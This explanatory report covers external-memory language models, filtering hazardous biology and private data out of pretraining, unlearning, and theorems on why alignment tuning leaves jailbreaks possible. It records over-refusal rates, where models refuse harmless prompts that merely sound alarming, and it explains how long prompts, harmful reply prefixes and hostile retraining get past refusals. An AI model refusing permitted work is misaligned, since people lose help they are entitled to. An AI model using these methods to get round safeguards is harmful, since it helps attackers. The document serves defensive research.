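In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) designed a language model that uses an external database for specific facts. Later work calls this design a limited-memory language model. To build the database, they used a language model to mark specific facts throughout a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens, and stored 54.6 million of them. Each entry has a subject, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, date of birth, and August 15th, 1769. In the training text, a database lookup comes before each value.

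During pretraining, the model learns to write the lookup and to continue the sentence after the value. But the training algorithm ignores the model's predictions of the value itself, so a failure to predict Napoleon's birthday doesn't change the weights. When the finished model needs a date, it writes a query, the software finds the closest entry in the database, and the model continues from the value it receives. If the closest entry isn't similar enough to the query, the software rejects it.

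A small model could hardly store so many facts anyway. The largest one had 382 million parameters. Morris and colleagues estimated that a model can store 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, its weights could hold about 25 bits for each fact in the database, or roughly three characters of plain text, even if they held nothing else.

Zhao and colleagues had models with 124 million to 382 million parameters write short biographies. They scored the share of claims that a trusted source supported, with a penalty for very short texts. The largest limited-memory model scored 31.9%, compared with 14.0% for a model of the same size trained normally on the same text. Llama 2 7B, which has about 18 times as many parameters, scored slightly higher, at 34.0%.

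This change in training produced a large improvement, but about two thirds of the claims in the biographies still lacked support. The database supplies only the values, while the model chooses what to look up and writes the rest of the text. Zhao and colleagues state that their method doesn't guarantee factual output, because the database contains errors and the software sometimes matches a query to the wrong entry, though they point out that such errors are easy to trace.

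Ordinary retrieval was sometimes better. Zhao and colleagues compared their limited-memory model with a normal model that received four relevant Wikipedia articles, both with 355 million parameters. The limited-memory model did better on biographies, scoring 23.9% to the normal model's 20.1%. The model with the articles did better at completing sentences with one missing fact, scoring 75.8% to 58.7%, perhaps because a whole article can contain facts that nobody has turned into a database entry.

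### Fewer misreadings, more wrong entries

Facts don't always fit into a subject, a relation and a value. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces these entries with short pieces of text copied from the training documents. When the model needs a fact, the software takes the list of numbers representing the model's internal state and finds the entry whose stored numbers are closest. Because this list serves as the query instead of words, the query can reflect everything the model has read so far. The Wikipedia version of the database has about 240 million entries, each linked to its source document.

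The table shows results for models with 360 million parameters, all trained on Wikipedia. PopQA contains questions about less well-known subjects, and SimpleQA Verified is a corrected version of SimpleQA.

| Model | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | Biographies | Sentence completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 16.2 | 0.3 | 10.0 | 46.3 |
| Written queries, as in Zhao and colleagues' design | 26.6 | 5.6 | 22.9 | 47.4 |
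| Internal-state queries (Co-LMLM) | 46.5 | 21.2 | 34.2 | 47.4 |
| The same model with its database switched off | 13.5 | 0.7 | 18.7 | 27.4 |

A version trained on more web text scored 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified. Feldman and colleagues note that this is about level with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the public leaderboard. But the benchmark is meant to measure what models know from their weights, and the small model could look facts up while the larger ones couldn't. The small model also did not correctly answer nearly four in five questions.

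Its failures have different causes from those in RAGTruth and HalluHard. Feldman and colleagues analysed the web-trained version's errors on PopQA and found that most came from retrieving the wrong entry. Fewer came from not looking anything up, and the model rarely misused a fact that it had retrieved correctly. The software inserts each entry directly into the text as a short phrase, which leaves little to misread. Finding the right phrase among hundreds of millions is now the harder task. Forcing the model to look something up before answering raised its scores by up to 9.3 points, so it had also sometimes skipped lookups that it needed.

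The last row of the table shows that training moved much of the factual knowledge out of the weights, but not all of it. With the database switched off, the model still completed 27.4% of the sentences correctly. It could also still write fluent biographies, but more than 80% of their claims had no support. A model without stored facts doesn't automatically stop when a lookup fails, because it has learned how biographies sound and can still produce a plausible date. It needs to be trained to abstain as much as any other model does.

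Nobody has shown that these designs work at the size of a commercial assistant. The models are hundreds of times smaller than many in current use, and the tests mostly cover the kind of facts found in Wikipedia. Alignment tuning could also make Co-LMLM's queries match the wrong database entries, because the database's index consists of the model's own internal states, which tuning may alter. Feldman and colleagues leave adapting the index to future work.

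### What a developer can guarantee

External storage removes one cause of hallucination. A model that can look up a birthday doesn't need to have seen it many times in training, so the once-seen bound no longer limits how accurate its answers can be. The developer can also correct an outdated fact by editing one entry instead of retraining the model.

A developer with a complete database can also guarantee that every cited source exists. An ordinary program can look up each case name in a draft and block the reply if any name is missing from the database. This check doesn't rely on the model's judgement, and it would have caught the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*. There is no complete list of sources on the open web, but a program can at least test whether a link opens.

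No comparably simple program can check whether a real case supports the sentence that cites it. That requires reading both the case and the sentence, and a language model doing the check can misread them too. A tool could avoid paraphrase by replying only with exact quotations from the database. It would never misquote a judge, but it could still return a passage that answers a different question or comes from a decision that a higher court has since overturned.

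## Keeping hazardous and private data out of the weights

A developer who moves birthdays from the weights into a database still wants the model to give people's birthdays. There is other material that the developer may not want the model to have at all, such as technical knowledge useful for making biological weapons, or a stranger's medical records. If such material never enters the weights, even a successful jailbreak can't extract it. The argument for this remedy has four premises:

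1. A model can't reveal what it never learned.
2. A filter can find the material that has to go.
3. The harm depends on that material, not on the model's general ability.
4. Nobody can hand the material back to the model, and the model can't work it out from what remains.

A model can't reveal what it never learned, except by a lucky guess. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review, cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, so a developer would have to keep hazardous or private material out at that stage. The alternative is to remove hazardous knowledge after the model has learned it, which has worked badly so far.

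### Knowledge that unlearning only hides

Unlearning trains a finished model further to remove something it knows. In one widely used method, RMU, this training makes hazardous text produce random-looking activity inside the network, while other text produces about the same activity as before. The model then does badly on questions about the hazardous subject, either because the knowledge is gone or because it is still in the weights but the model no longer uses it.

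In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a test of whether unlearning erases information from a model's weights or only suppresses it. They chose facts that don't help anyone guess one another and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they retrained the model on some of the facts and tested it on the rest. If unlearning had erased the rest, this retraining could not have brought them back. But for facts that the models had learned in pretraining, most of the accuracy returned, and it stayed well above half its original level for every unlearning method tested.

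Their one exception was a set of invented birthdays that they taught a model after pretraining. An early version contained duplicate names with different dates. After they fixed this, retraining no longer recovered the birthdays, so unlearning seemed to have worked. Researchers who test unlearning only on facts they have recently taught a model may therefore overestimate how well it works.

A. Feder Cooper and colleagues argued in the same year that even perfect removal would achieve less than people expect. Deleting the influence of certain training examples doesn't stop a model from producing similar content, because it can generalize from the examples that remain. Blocking an output leaves the information in the weights. Their point about generalization also applies to data filtering.

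### How Deep Ignorance filtered its training text

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), is probably the most thorough public test of data filtering. They trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological threats. As a stand-in for dangerous information, they used what they call proxy knowledge, which is fairly harmless but close to the dangerous kind.

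Their pipeline filters documents in two stages. The first uses a blocklist of terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any document with fewer than two of these terms passes without further checks. The project's blog post, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, reports a list of about 6,000 terms and over 400 million documents to filter. About nine in ten passed the first stage. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents could examine the rest. Running it took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train a model.

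O'Brien and colleagues finished pretraining with a shorter phase that contained more instructional and specialised text, as developers often do. In the main phase, both of their filters removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the total. In the shorter phase, the strong filter again removed every flagged document (9.36%), while the weak filter used the classifier to keep the harmless ones and removed only 4.96%. The main result therefore depends heavily on a crude list of words.

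Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions written by experts. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on this test, so they discarded the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, they gave the model each option separately and compared the probabilities it assigned to them.

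The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. On multiple-choice questions, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Filtering did not appear to reduce general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

### The cost of hostile retraining

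Someone who downloads a model's weights can try to teach it the subject filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by retraining their models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. According to *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, the filtered models' scores can improve but stay well below those of the unfiltered model. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Even retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

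How well this resistance holds depends on the attacker's resources. Each retraining run took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or about $100 at $3 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't very much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to do 100 steps could almost certainly do more. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and a collection of actually dangerous documents could require scarcer expertise. That might stop an amateur, but it is a weak obstacle for a government or a well-funded group with its own scientists.

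Developers may be able to make it even harder for an attacker to train the filtered knowledge back into a model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject. They alternated normal pretraining on filtered text with steps that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical articles as with filtering alone. This result is for a model with a billion parameters.

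In an earlier attempt to go beyond filtering, O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately false biology to the training text, hoping the models would learn the errors. The filtered models' test scores often rose instead. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject's vocabulary to exploit patterns in the test.

### What filters miss and what they remove

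Anthropic's results were much weaker. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and report a 33% relative reduction in hazardous capabilities. Accuracy on WMDP questions, where guessing gives 25%, fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The unfiltered model beat guessing by only 8.7 points, and filtering removed 2.9 of them. Ordinary abilities did not drop significantly, and the researchers did not test hostile retraining.

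They also found that a classifier can do well in tests and fail on real text. Of six kinds of classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written definition of what to flag was the best at sorting test documents. It was too expensive to run on everything, so they tried using it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. With this check, the trained model's hazardous score rose slightly instead of falling. Language models had written the test documents, and real pretraining text may have been too different from them.

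The two projects used different models and tests, so they aren't directly comparable. But O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred on the side of removing too much, and this willingness to lose harmless text probably helped them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that their filter caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. If one in a thousand of 400 million documents were hazardous, a filter that caught 98% of them would still miss about 8,000.

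A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents also handles mixed pages badly. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from short quotations in English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore used a classifier to check each token, so the model could still learn from the rest of the page. Their stricter version replaced each flagged token with a placeholder. They too removed medical content as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

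At the largest size, the model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. These figures somewhat overstate the method's effect, because they measure how well the model predicts medical text, which the filter keeps it from training on. Exam questions are a fairer test, and the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

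Filtering became more effective as the models grew. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trend in models trained on protein sequences instead of prose. In models with up to 3 billion parameters, leaving viral proteins out of the training data worsened performance on viral proteins, especially in the larger models, and did not harm performance elsewhere.

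This trend may not continue up to the size of a commercial assistant. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective, although removing more text could compensate, with some loss of other abilities. They warn that a capable enough model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses. If so, filtering would become less effective again beyond some size.

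### Confining a subject to part of the network

A developer can keep hazardous text in the training data but control which part of the network learns from it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to choose which weights each training example may change. After training, the developer deletes the part of the network that holds the unwanted subject.

Shilov and colleagues tested an improved version on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. The remaining articles could change all the weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

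This method is designed to cope with unlabelled hazardous text. Once the reserved part starts to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too. To test this, the researchers trained a smaller model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as a normal model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

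The Wikipedia model also resisted retraining. The table shows how many tokens of biology text each version needed to match the unfiltered model.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Confining biology to reserved weights, then deleting them | 92 million |

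Confinement thus matched the stricter filter without discarding all the articles on neighbouring subjects, though it made training 5–6% less efficient. One training run also gives a developer both a complete model for vetted researchers and a reduced one for everyone else. But the models tested were tiny, and biology made up 3.7% of their training text, probably a much larger share than hazardous material does in practice.

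*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move knowledge after pretraining, in a model whose layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, that can be removed individually. Moving hazardous knowledge into a few new experts and removing them still left 30.5 to 36.6 points of the WMDP-Bio score in the rest of the network. A separate cleanup step then removed these points. Relocating knowledge that a model already has is much harder than directing it while the model is learning.

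### Handing the material back

None of these methods prevents a user from pasting the missing text into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed to use the abstract, so the two safeguards complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

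O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the hazardous text, the user could have found it without the model. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can also explain a difficult paper, combine it with others and answer follow-up questions, which may matter more to a novice than finding it. If a filtered model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer could put the same weakness to use by connecting the model to a database of sensitive facts for approved scientists only, much as the external-memory models do for ordinary facts.

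A model might also reconstruct what the filter removed. A reader replying to O'Brien argued that knowledge of physics and chemistry, plus scattered mentions in news and fiction, might be enough to work out how to make a bomb. Preventing that would mean removing the sciences from the training data or weakening the model's reasoning. This objection becomes stronger as models improve at reasoning. The filtering experiments provide little evidence against it, because the models in *Deep Ignorance* had no training as assistants and their developers stopped training them once the unfiltered one could answer about half the questions on WMDP-Bio.

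### Where skill matters more than facts

Data filtering works best when the harm depends on precise facts found in few documents. Finding flaws in software mostly requires the ability to read a large program, follow what it does and notice mistakes, and companies pay for those abilities. A developer could remove every description of known attacks and still leave a model able to find new flaws. O'Brien is interested in filtering out knowledge of offensive hacking while keeping ordinary programming skill, but treats it as an open question and thinks it may be difficult. There seems to be no published measurement of how well it works.

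OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the model card, in which OpenAI says it filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". To test the worst case, OpenAI retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and let it browse the web for the biology tasks. The retrained model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI placed below its "High" risk level in both fields.

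These tests measure real danger better than a multiple-choice exam does, because they include retraining and, for biology, access to outside text. But OpenAI didn't publish results for an unfiltered gpt-oss, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the filter contributed. Nothing suggests that a biology filter explains the cybersecurity result, which is better understood as a limit on the model's general ability in 2025, so a stronger model with the same filter could fail the same test.

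Filtering also does little to change a model's willingness to comply. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which developers filtered out toxic and other harmful text, and the resulting models were sometimes less resistant to attacks after safety training. They suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge but not general tendencies such as rudeness or obedience, which a model can learn from almost any text. A model may need some examples of bad behaviour to learn what to refuse.

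### Personal data and differential privacy

Personal data raise a similar problem on a smaller scale, since a single page may contain the only mention of somebody's illness. Many developers try to remove such details before training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicate text to reduce memorisation and scrubbing sensitive personal information from all pretraining data. Scrubbing can work well, but details that the software fails to recognise can remain in the data.

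Differential privacy does provide a mathematical guarantee, and it doesn't require anyone to recognise personal data. Suppose $D$ and $D'$ are two collections of training text that differ in a single sequence. A training procedure $M$ satisfies the guarantee if, for every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

The training algorithm must therefore be almost equally likely to produce any given model whether or not a particular sequence was in the training text. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give more privacy. To meet the condition, the algorithm limits how much any one sequence can change the weights and adds random noise to every update.

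Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, has a guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for sequences of 1,024 tokens. Suppose one such sequence contains the only mention of a woman's birthday, and a model trained without that sequence would name the right date with probability 1/365. Since $e^2$ is about 7.4, a model trained with it would name the right date with probability at most 7.4/365, or about 2%. For a random 16-digit number, the limit is about one in nine billion.

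The guarantee weakens quickly with repetition. If three sequences mention the birthday, the factor becomes $e^6$, or about 403. The limit then exceeds 100%, so it rules out nothing, though the model may still fail to learn the date. Differential privacy is also a poor way to remove hazardous science, which usually appears in many documents, because it is designed to let a model learn whatever many sequences have in common.

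The privacy guarantee also makes models less capable. Google likened VaultGemma's performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The guarantee makes one cause of hallucination unavoidable, because a model that can't learn facts mentioned only once has to guess them or abstain.

### Whether a stripped model abstains or invents

Like the model with its external database switched off, a filtered model may still write fluently about things it doesn't know. Rathi and Radford gave their filtered models some training as chat assistants and asked them common health questions. Some replies were repetitive or irrelevant, but others were mostly coherent and completely false, including a claim that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Another language model graded the answers, and those from the models with token filtering were at least ten times less correct than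 the unfiltered model's.

Filtering a subject out of the training data may reduce the harm from jailbreaks, but it may also increase the number of false statements unless the model learns to abstain. A confident but false answer may be even less useful to someone seeking help with a weapon than a refusal, because it wastes time and materials. Patients and students, however, may get hallucinations that the unfiltered model might not have produced.

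A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject removed from its training data. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. On new health questions, the model trained with placeholders refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, without a notable increase in refusals of other requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. They think a model can easily learn to tell words it has practised from words it hasn't. This only works for the removed subject as a whole. Their filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily train them to refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

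### What a jailbreak can still obtain

Training a filtered model to refuse adds only an ordinary safeguard, which a jailbreak may get around. The model may then comply with a forbidden request, but it can reveal less about the dangerous subject. O'Brien expects a model with almost no knowledge of that subject to be of little use to an attacker, even if it never refuses.

The evidence supports this for specialised facts in models with up to about 7 billion parameters and no access to outside text, but it is weaker for the largest models. Anthropic considered filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons and decided against it. A member of its safeguards team said that removing only the most specific information had fairly small effects, while removing enough to make the model truly unhelpful for weapons work would probably have left it without a very broad range of biology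 and chemistry knowledge. He also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic relies mainly on safety classifiers instead. It hasn't published the measurements behind this decision, so outsiders can't tell whether a better filter would have changed it.

Most of the published experiments also measure knowledge through exam questions or text prediction. None of them compared how well people do a realistic task with jailbroken versions of the filtered and unfiltered models, which would show more directly how much help filtering removes.

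## What alignment tuning can and cannot remove

Data filtering can't remove knowledge that a model also needs for legitimate work, so developers rely on alignment tuning to teach the model when to withhold it. They also use tuning to teach the model not to make unfounded claims. Tuning makes harmful replies much rarer, but several papers claim to prove that it can't eliminate them.

### Why tuning leaves some probability behind

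Developers who tune a model with rewards usually also penalize it for drifting too far from the model they started with. Without this penalty, the model might earn its rewards in some trivial way, such as refusing everything. The best possible compromise between reward and drift has a simple form. If $P_0(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for that reply, then the tuned model's probability is

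$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $\lambda$ is larger when the penalty is weaker, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the starting model is as likely to comply with a dangerous request as to refuse it. If the reward for refusing is 4.6 higher than the reward for complying and $\lambda$ is 3, tuning divides the odds of compliance by $e^{13.8}$, so the model complies about one time in a million. A larger reward gap would lower that probability further, but no finite gap would bring it to zero.

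A better training algorithm may not help much. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the largest gain in reward any method can achieve for a given amount of drift. In its experiments, generating several replies and keeping the best already came close to that limit.

### How a prompt can raise a small probability

One in a million would be a very good rate if the prompt had no effect on it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked how far a user can raise such a probability by choosing the prompt. They describe the tuned model's output as a mixture of two sources of text:

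$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

$P_-$ is an ill-behaved component with a small weight $\alpha$, and $P_+$ is a well-behaved component with the remaining weight. They are a way of describing the model's output as a mixture, not separate parts of the network.

A prompt gives evidence about which author is at work. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favor of the ill-behaved component after a prompt $s$ are the prior odds multiplied by how much more likely $s$ is under $P_-$ than under $P_+$. If each sentence contributes $\beta$ nats of evidence on average, then after $n$ sentences the odds are roughly

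$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\, e^{\beta n}.$$

A nat of evidence multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.72, so half a nat multiplies them by about 1.65. The table shows what happens when the ill-behaved component starts with a weight of one in a million and each sentence adds half a nat.

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds for the ill-behaved component | Its share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
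| 10 | 1 to 6,700 | 0.015% |
| 20 | 1 to 45 | 2.2% |
| 28 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 36 | 66 to 1 | 98.5% |

The odds become even after about 28 sentences, because $\ln(1{,}000{,}000)/0.5$ is about 27.6. If the developer tunes the model until the weight is a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only 14 more sentences. Each further reduction in the weight therefore adds little protection.

Wolf and colleagues' main theorem makes this precise. They score every sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. If the ill-behaved component's average score never rises above some negative number $\gamma$, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, with a length of

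$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences. With the numbers above and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is about 35 sentences.

Some common precautions mean this prompt has to be longer, but they don't change the conclusion. If the developer generates 100 replies and shows only the best-behaved one, the prompt has to be longer by $\ln(100)/\beta$, or about nine sentences. A standing instruction to behave well adds a length roughly proportional to its own. In a conversation, the model's own refusals are evidence for the well-behaved component, so the user has to write more to outweigh them.

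### How well the assumptions hold

Any model's output can be divided mathematically into two components in infinitely many ways, but the theorem needs a division in which the ill-behaved component keeps behaving badly after every possible prompt. A model might instead produce an occasional harmful sentence in scattered circumstances and then return to normal, which would leave no stable component for a prompt to strengthen. Wolf and colleagues found that Llama models represent well-behaved and ill-behaved statements in separate clusters. This is consistent with the theorem's assumption, but a model could separate statements this way even if its own output were not such a mixture.

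The two components must also stay distinguishable, so that each new sentence adds at least $\beta$ nats of evidence however long the prompt already is. Suppose the first sentence adds 0.5 nats and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total never exceeds 1 nat, so a weight of one in a million never rises above three in a million. If the evidence fades more slowly, with sentence number $k$ adding $0.5/k$ nats, the odds eventually become even, but only after more than 500 billion sentences, and a model with a million-token context window has room for perhaps 50,000.

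A limit on prompt length can therefore protect a model if the evidence is weak or fades. Wolf and colleagues' measurements suggest that the evidence is neither weak nor fading. They estimate that $\beta$ is between 5 and 20 nats per sentence, far more than the 0.5 in the example, and that $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is between 18 and 30, which gives even odds after about one to six sentences. For a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, they estimated three sentences, close to what they observed in a test.

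These measurements have weaknesses. Nobody knows how to extract a model's ill-behaved component, so Wolf and colleagues used a copy of the model trained to show the unwanted behaviour. This copy is probably easier to distinguish from the original than a natural component would be, which would inflate the measured $\beta$. The behaviours tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which a model can express in any sentence, whereas working instructions for a weapon require many correct details over a long reply. The theorem covers only the behaviour of the next sentence, and an ill-behaved component may comply with the request but lack the knowledge to give correct instructions.

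Tuning might even make a bad behaviour easier to bring out. $\beta$ was about five times larger in the tuned model than in its base version, so Wolf and colleagues conjecture that tuning lowers the weight of a behaviour but makes it more distinct. If so, the developer would have to reduce a weight of one in a hundred to one in ten billion to offset the fivefold rise in $\beta$. Two behaviours in one family of models are weak evidence for this, and Wolf and colleagues leave the question open.

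The theorem is sound, given its assumptions. It doesn't apply if the ill-behaved component has exactly zero weight or if the prompt stops providing evidence for that component. It also covers only a model with fixed weights that responds to text, so it doesn't rule out defenses that check replies separately or alter the model's internal activity as it runs. Wolf and colleagues recommend research on the second approach.

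### Other claims that jailbreaks are unavoidable

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming two components. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a dangerous procedure, and a query, the wording around it. The attacker can change only the query. A model counts as jailbroken if its total probability of giving a harmful reply reaches a small threshold. Rewording the query can shift the model's output probabilities by at most a distance $\epsilon$, and the attacker succeeds with probability at least

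$$1 - \gamma_s\,\bigl(1 - \Phi(a_\epsilon)\bigr).$$

The factor $1 - \Phi(a_\epsilon)$ estimates how much of the space of possible output probabilities is both safe and out of the attacker's reach. It is tiny when there are many more harmful replies than safe ones. The factor $\gamma_s$ measures how strongly tuning concentrates models in that region, compared with picking a point at random.

Suppose the region makes up a millionth of the space. If tuning makes a model at most a thousand times more likely than chance to land at any point in it, a jailbreak exists with a probability of at least 99.9%. If the factor is a million, the lower bound is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. But tuning is meant to concentrate models in that region. Su and colleagues state this condition, yet they call the theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", which is stronger than what they prove. They also assume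 that the attacker can move the output by $\epsilon$ towards harm, so the theorem doesn't establish how far an attacker can move a real model, which is the main question.

Their practical proposal doesn't depend on the theorem. The usual penalty for drift keeps the tuned model close to a starting model that may comply with harmful requests. For harmful requests only, Su and colleagues instead kept it close to how the starting model responds when a reminder about ethical standards precedes the request. On the HarmBench test, the average success rate of eleven kinds of prompting, including plain requests, fell from 42.0% to 37.0%. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, it fell from 28.4% to 20.9%. The model's helpfulness score fell only slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6 out of 10, but more than a third of the HarmBench attempts still succeeded.

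*Jailbreak Paradox* (Rao, Choudhury and Aditya, 2024), a paper marked as work in progress, argues that some models can have no perfect jailbreak detector. It supposes that the most powerful jailbreakable model has such a detector. Adding the detector would create a more powerful model, which it calls a contradiction. But if the new model can't be jailbroken, the original is still the most powerful jailbreakable model, so there is no contradiction. There may also be no most powerful jailbreakable model, just as there is no largest whole number.

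Their second claim is that a weaker model can't detect every jailbreak of a stronger one. That is plausible, but a model that is worse at a task can sometimes still recognise misconduct in it. In their experiment, three models judged nine replies to jailbreak prompts in Tamil. GPT-4o judged seven correctly, a Llama model with extra Tamil training two, and the original Llama 2 none. Llama 2 understood almost no Tamil, so its failure shows little about whether a weaker model can detect jailbreaks of a stronger one in a language both know.

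Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, begin by calling tuning "support-preserving" if every reply that was possible before tuning is still possible afterwards. They then prove that if harmful replies had some probability before such tuning, they still have some probability after it. The proof is correct but does little more than restate the assumption.

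A language model's standard output formula gives every token a positive probability, so even pages of gibberish are technically possible. But a harmful reply of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one in 100,000, has a probability of $10^{-1000}$ and will never appear in practice. Wolf and colleagues' theorem is more worrying because it gives conditions under which a prompt can make a tiny probability large. Dutt and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that such a prompt exists, and it doesn't cover the many systems that set the probability of unlikely tokens to zero before choosing one.

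Dutt and colleagues further claim that any filter that can make only a limited number of checks must let some harm through. A filter that replaces every reply with a refusal is a counterexample, so the claim needs to require that the filter leave the model useful. Their experiments are suggestive at best. For the largest model tested, with a filter that picked the least risky of several replies, the share of harmful replies fell from 24% with one query to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. They interpret this as levelling off above zero, but the rate was still falling, and they identified harmful replies using a list of keywords and patterns.

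### Refusals that depend on the first few words

None of these theorems describes how tuning changes a particular model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared tuned models with their base versions token by token. On harmful replies, the two versions' predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

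Those first tokens were nearly always a stock phrase. In a test of 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Gemma 7B, an open-weight model from Google, began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable".

Starting replies with a refusal phrase accounts for much of a tuned model's safety. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the test requests. When Qi and colleagues forced its replies to start with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the base version of Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Text that begins with a refusal seldom goes on to comply, and a base model has already learned this pattern from ordinary writing. Tuning can therefore make a model look safe just by making its replies more likely to start with a refusal phrase.

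Once a reply had begun harmfully, the tuned models' rate of harmful continuations rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. Qi and colleagues trace this weakness to the training data. People who write example replies don't write ones that start to help with a crime and then refuse. In training by rewards, the model's own replies soon begin with refusals, so it gets almost no practice at stopping a harmful reply partway through.

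Further training, even on harmless material, can also weaken refusals.

### Training that reaches further into the reply

To supply the missing examples, Qi and colleagues trained models on replies that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. They report that this often made the models meaningfully more robust to several common attacks.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested this remedy independently on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. For four sets of harmful requests, they gave the model the first 500 tokens of a harmful reply and checked whether it refused to continue. They also measured how often it refused harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process.

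| Method | Refused to continue a harmful reply | Refused harmless prompts that sound alarming |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Training on replies that switch to a refusal | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
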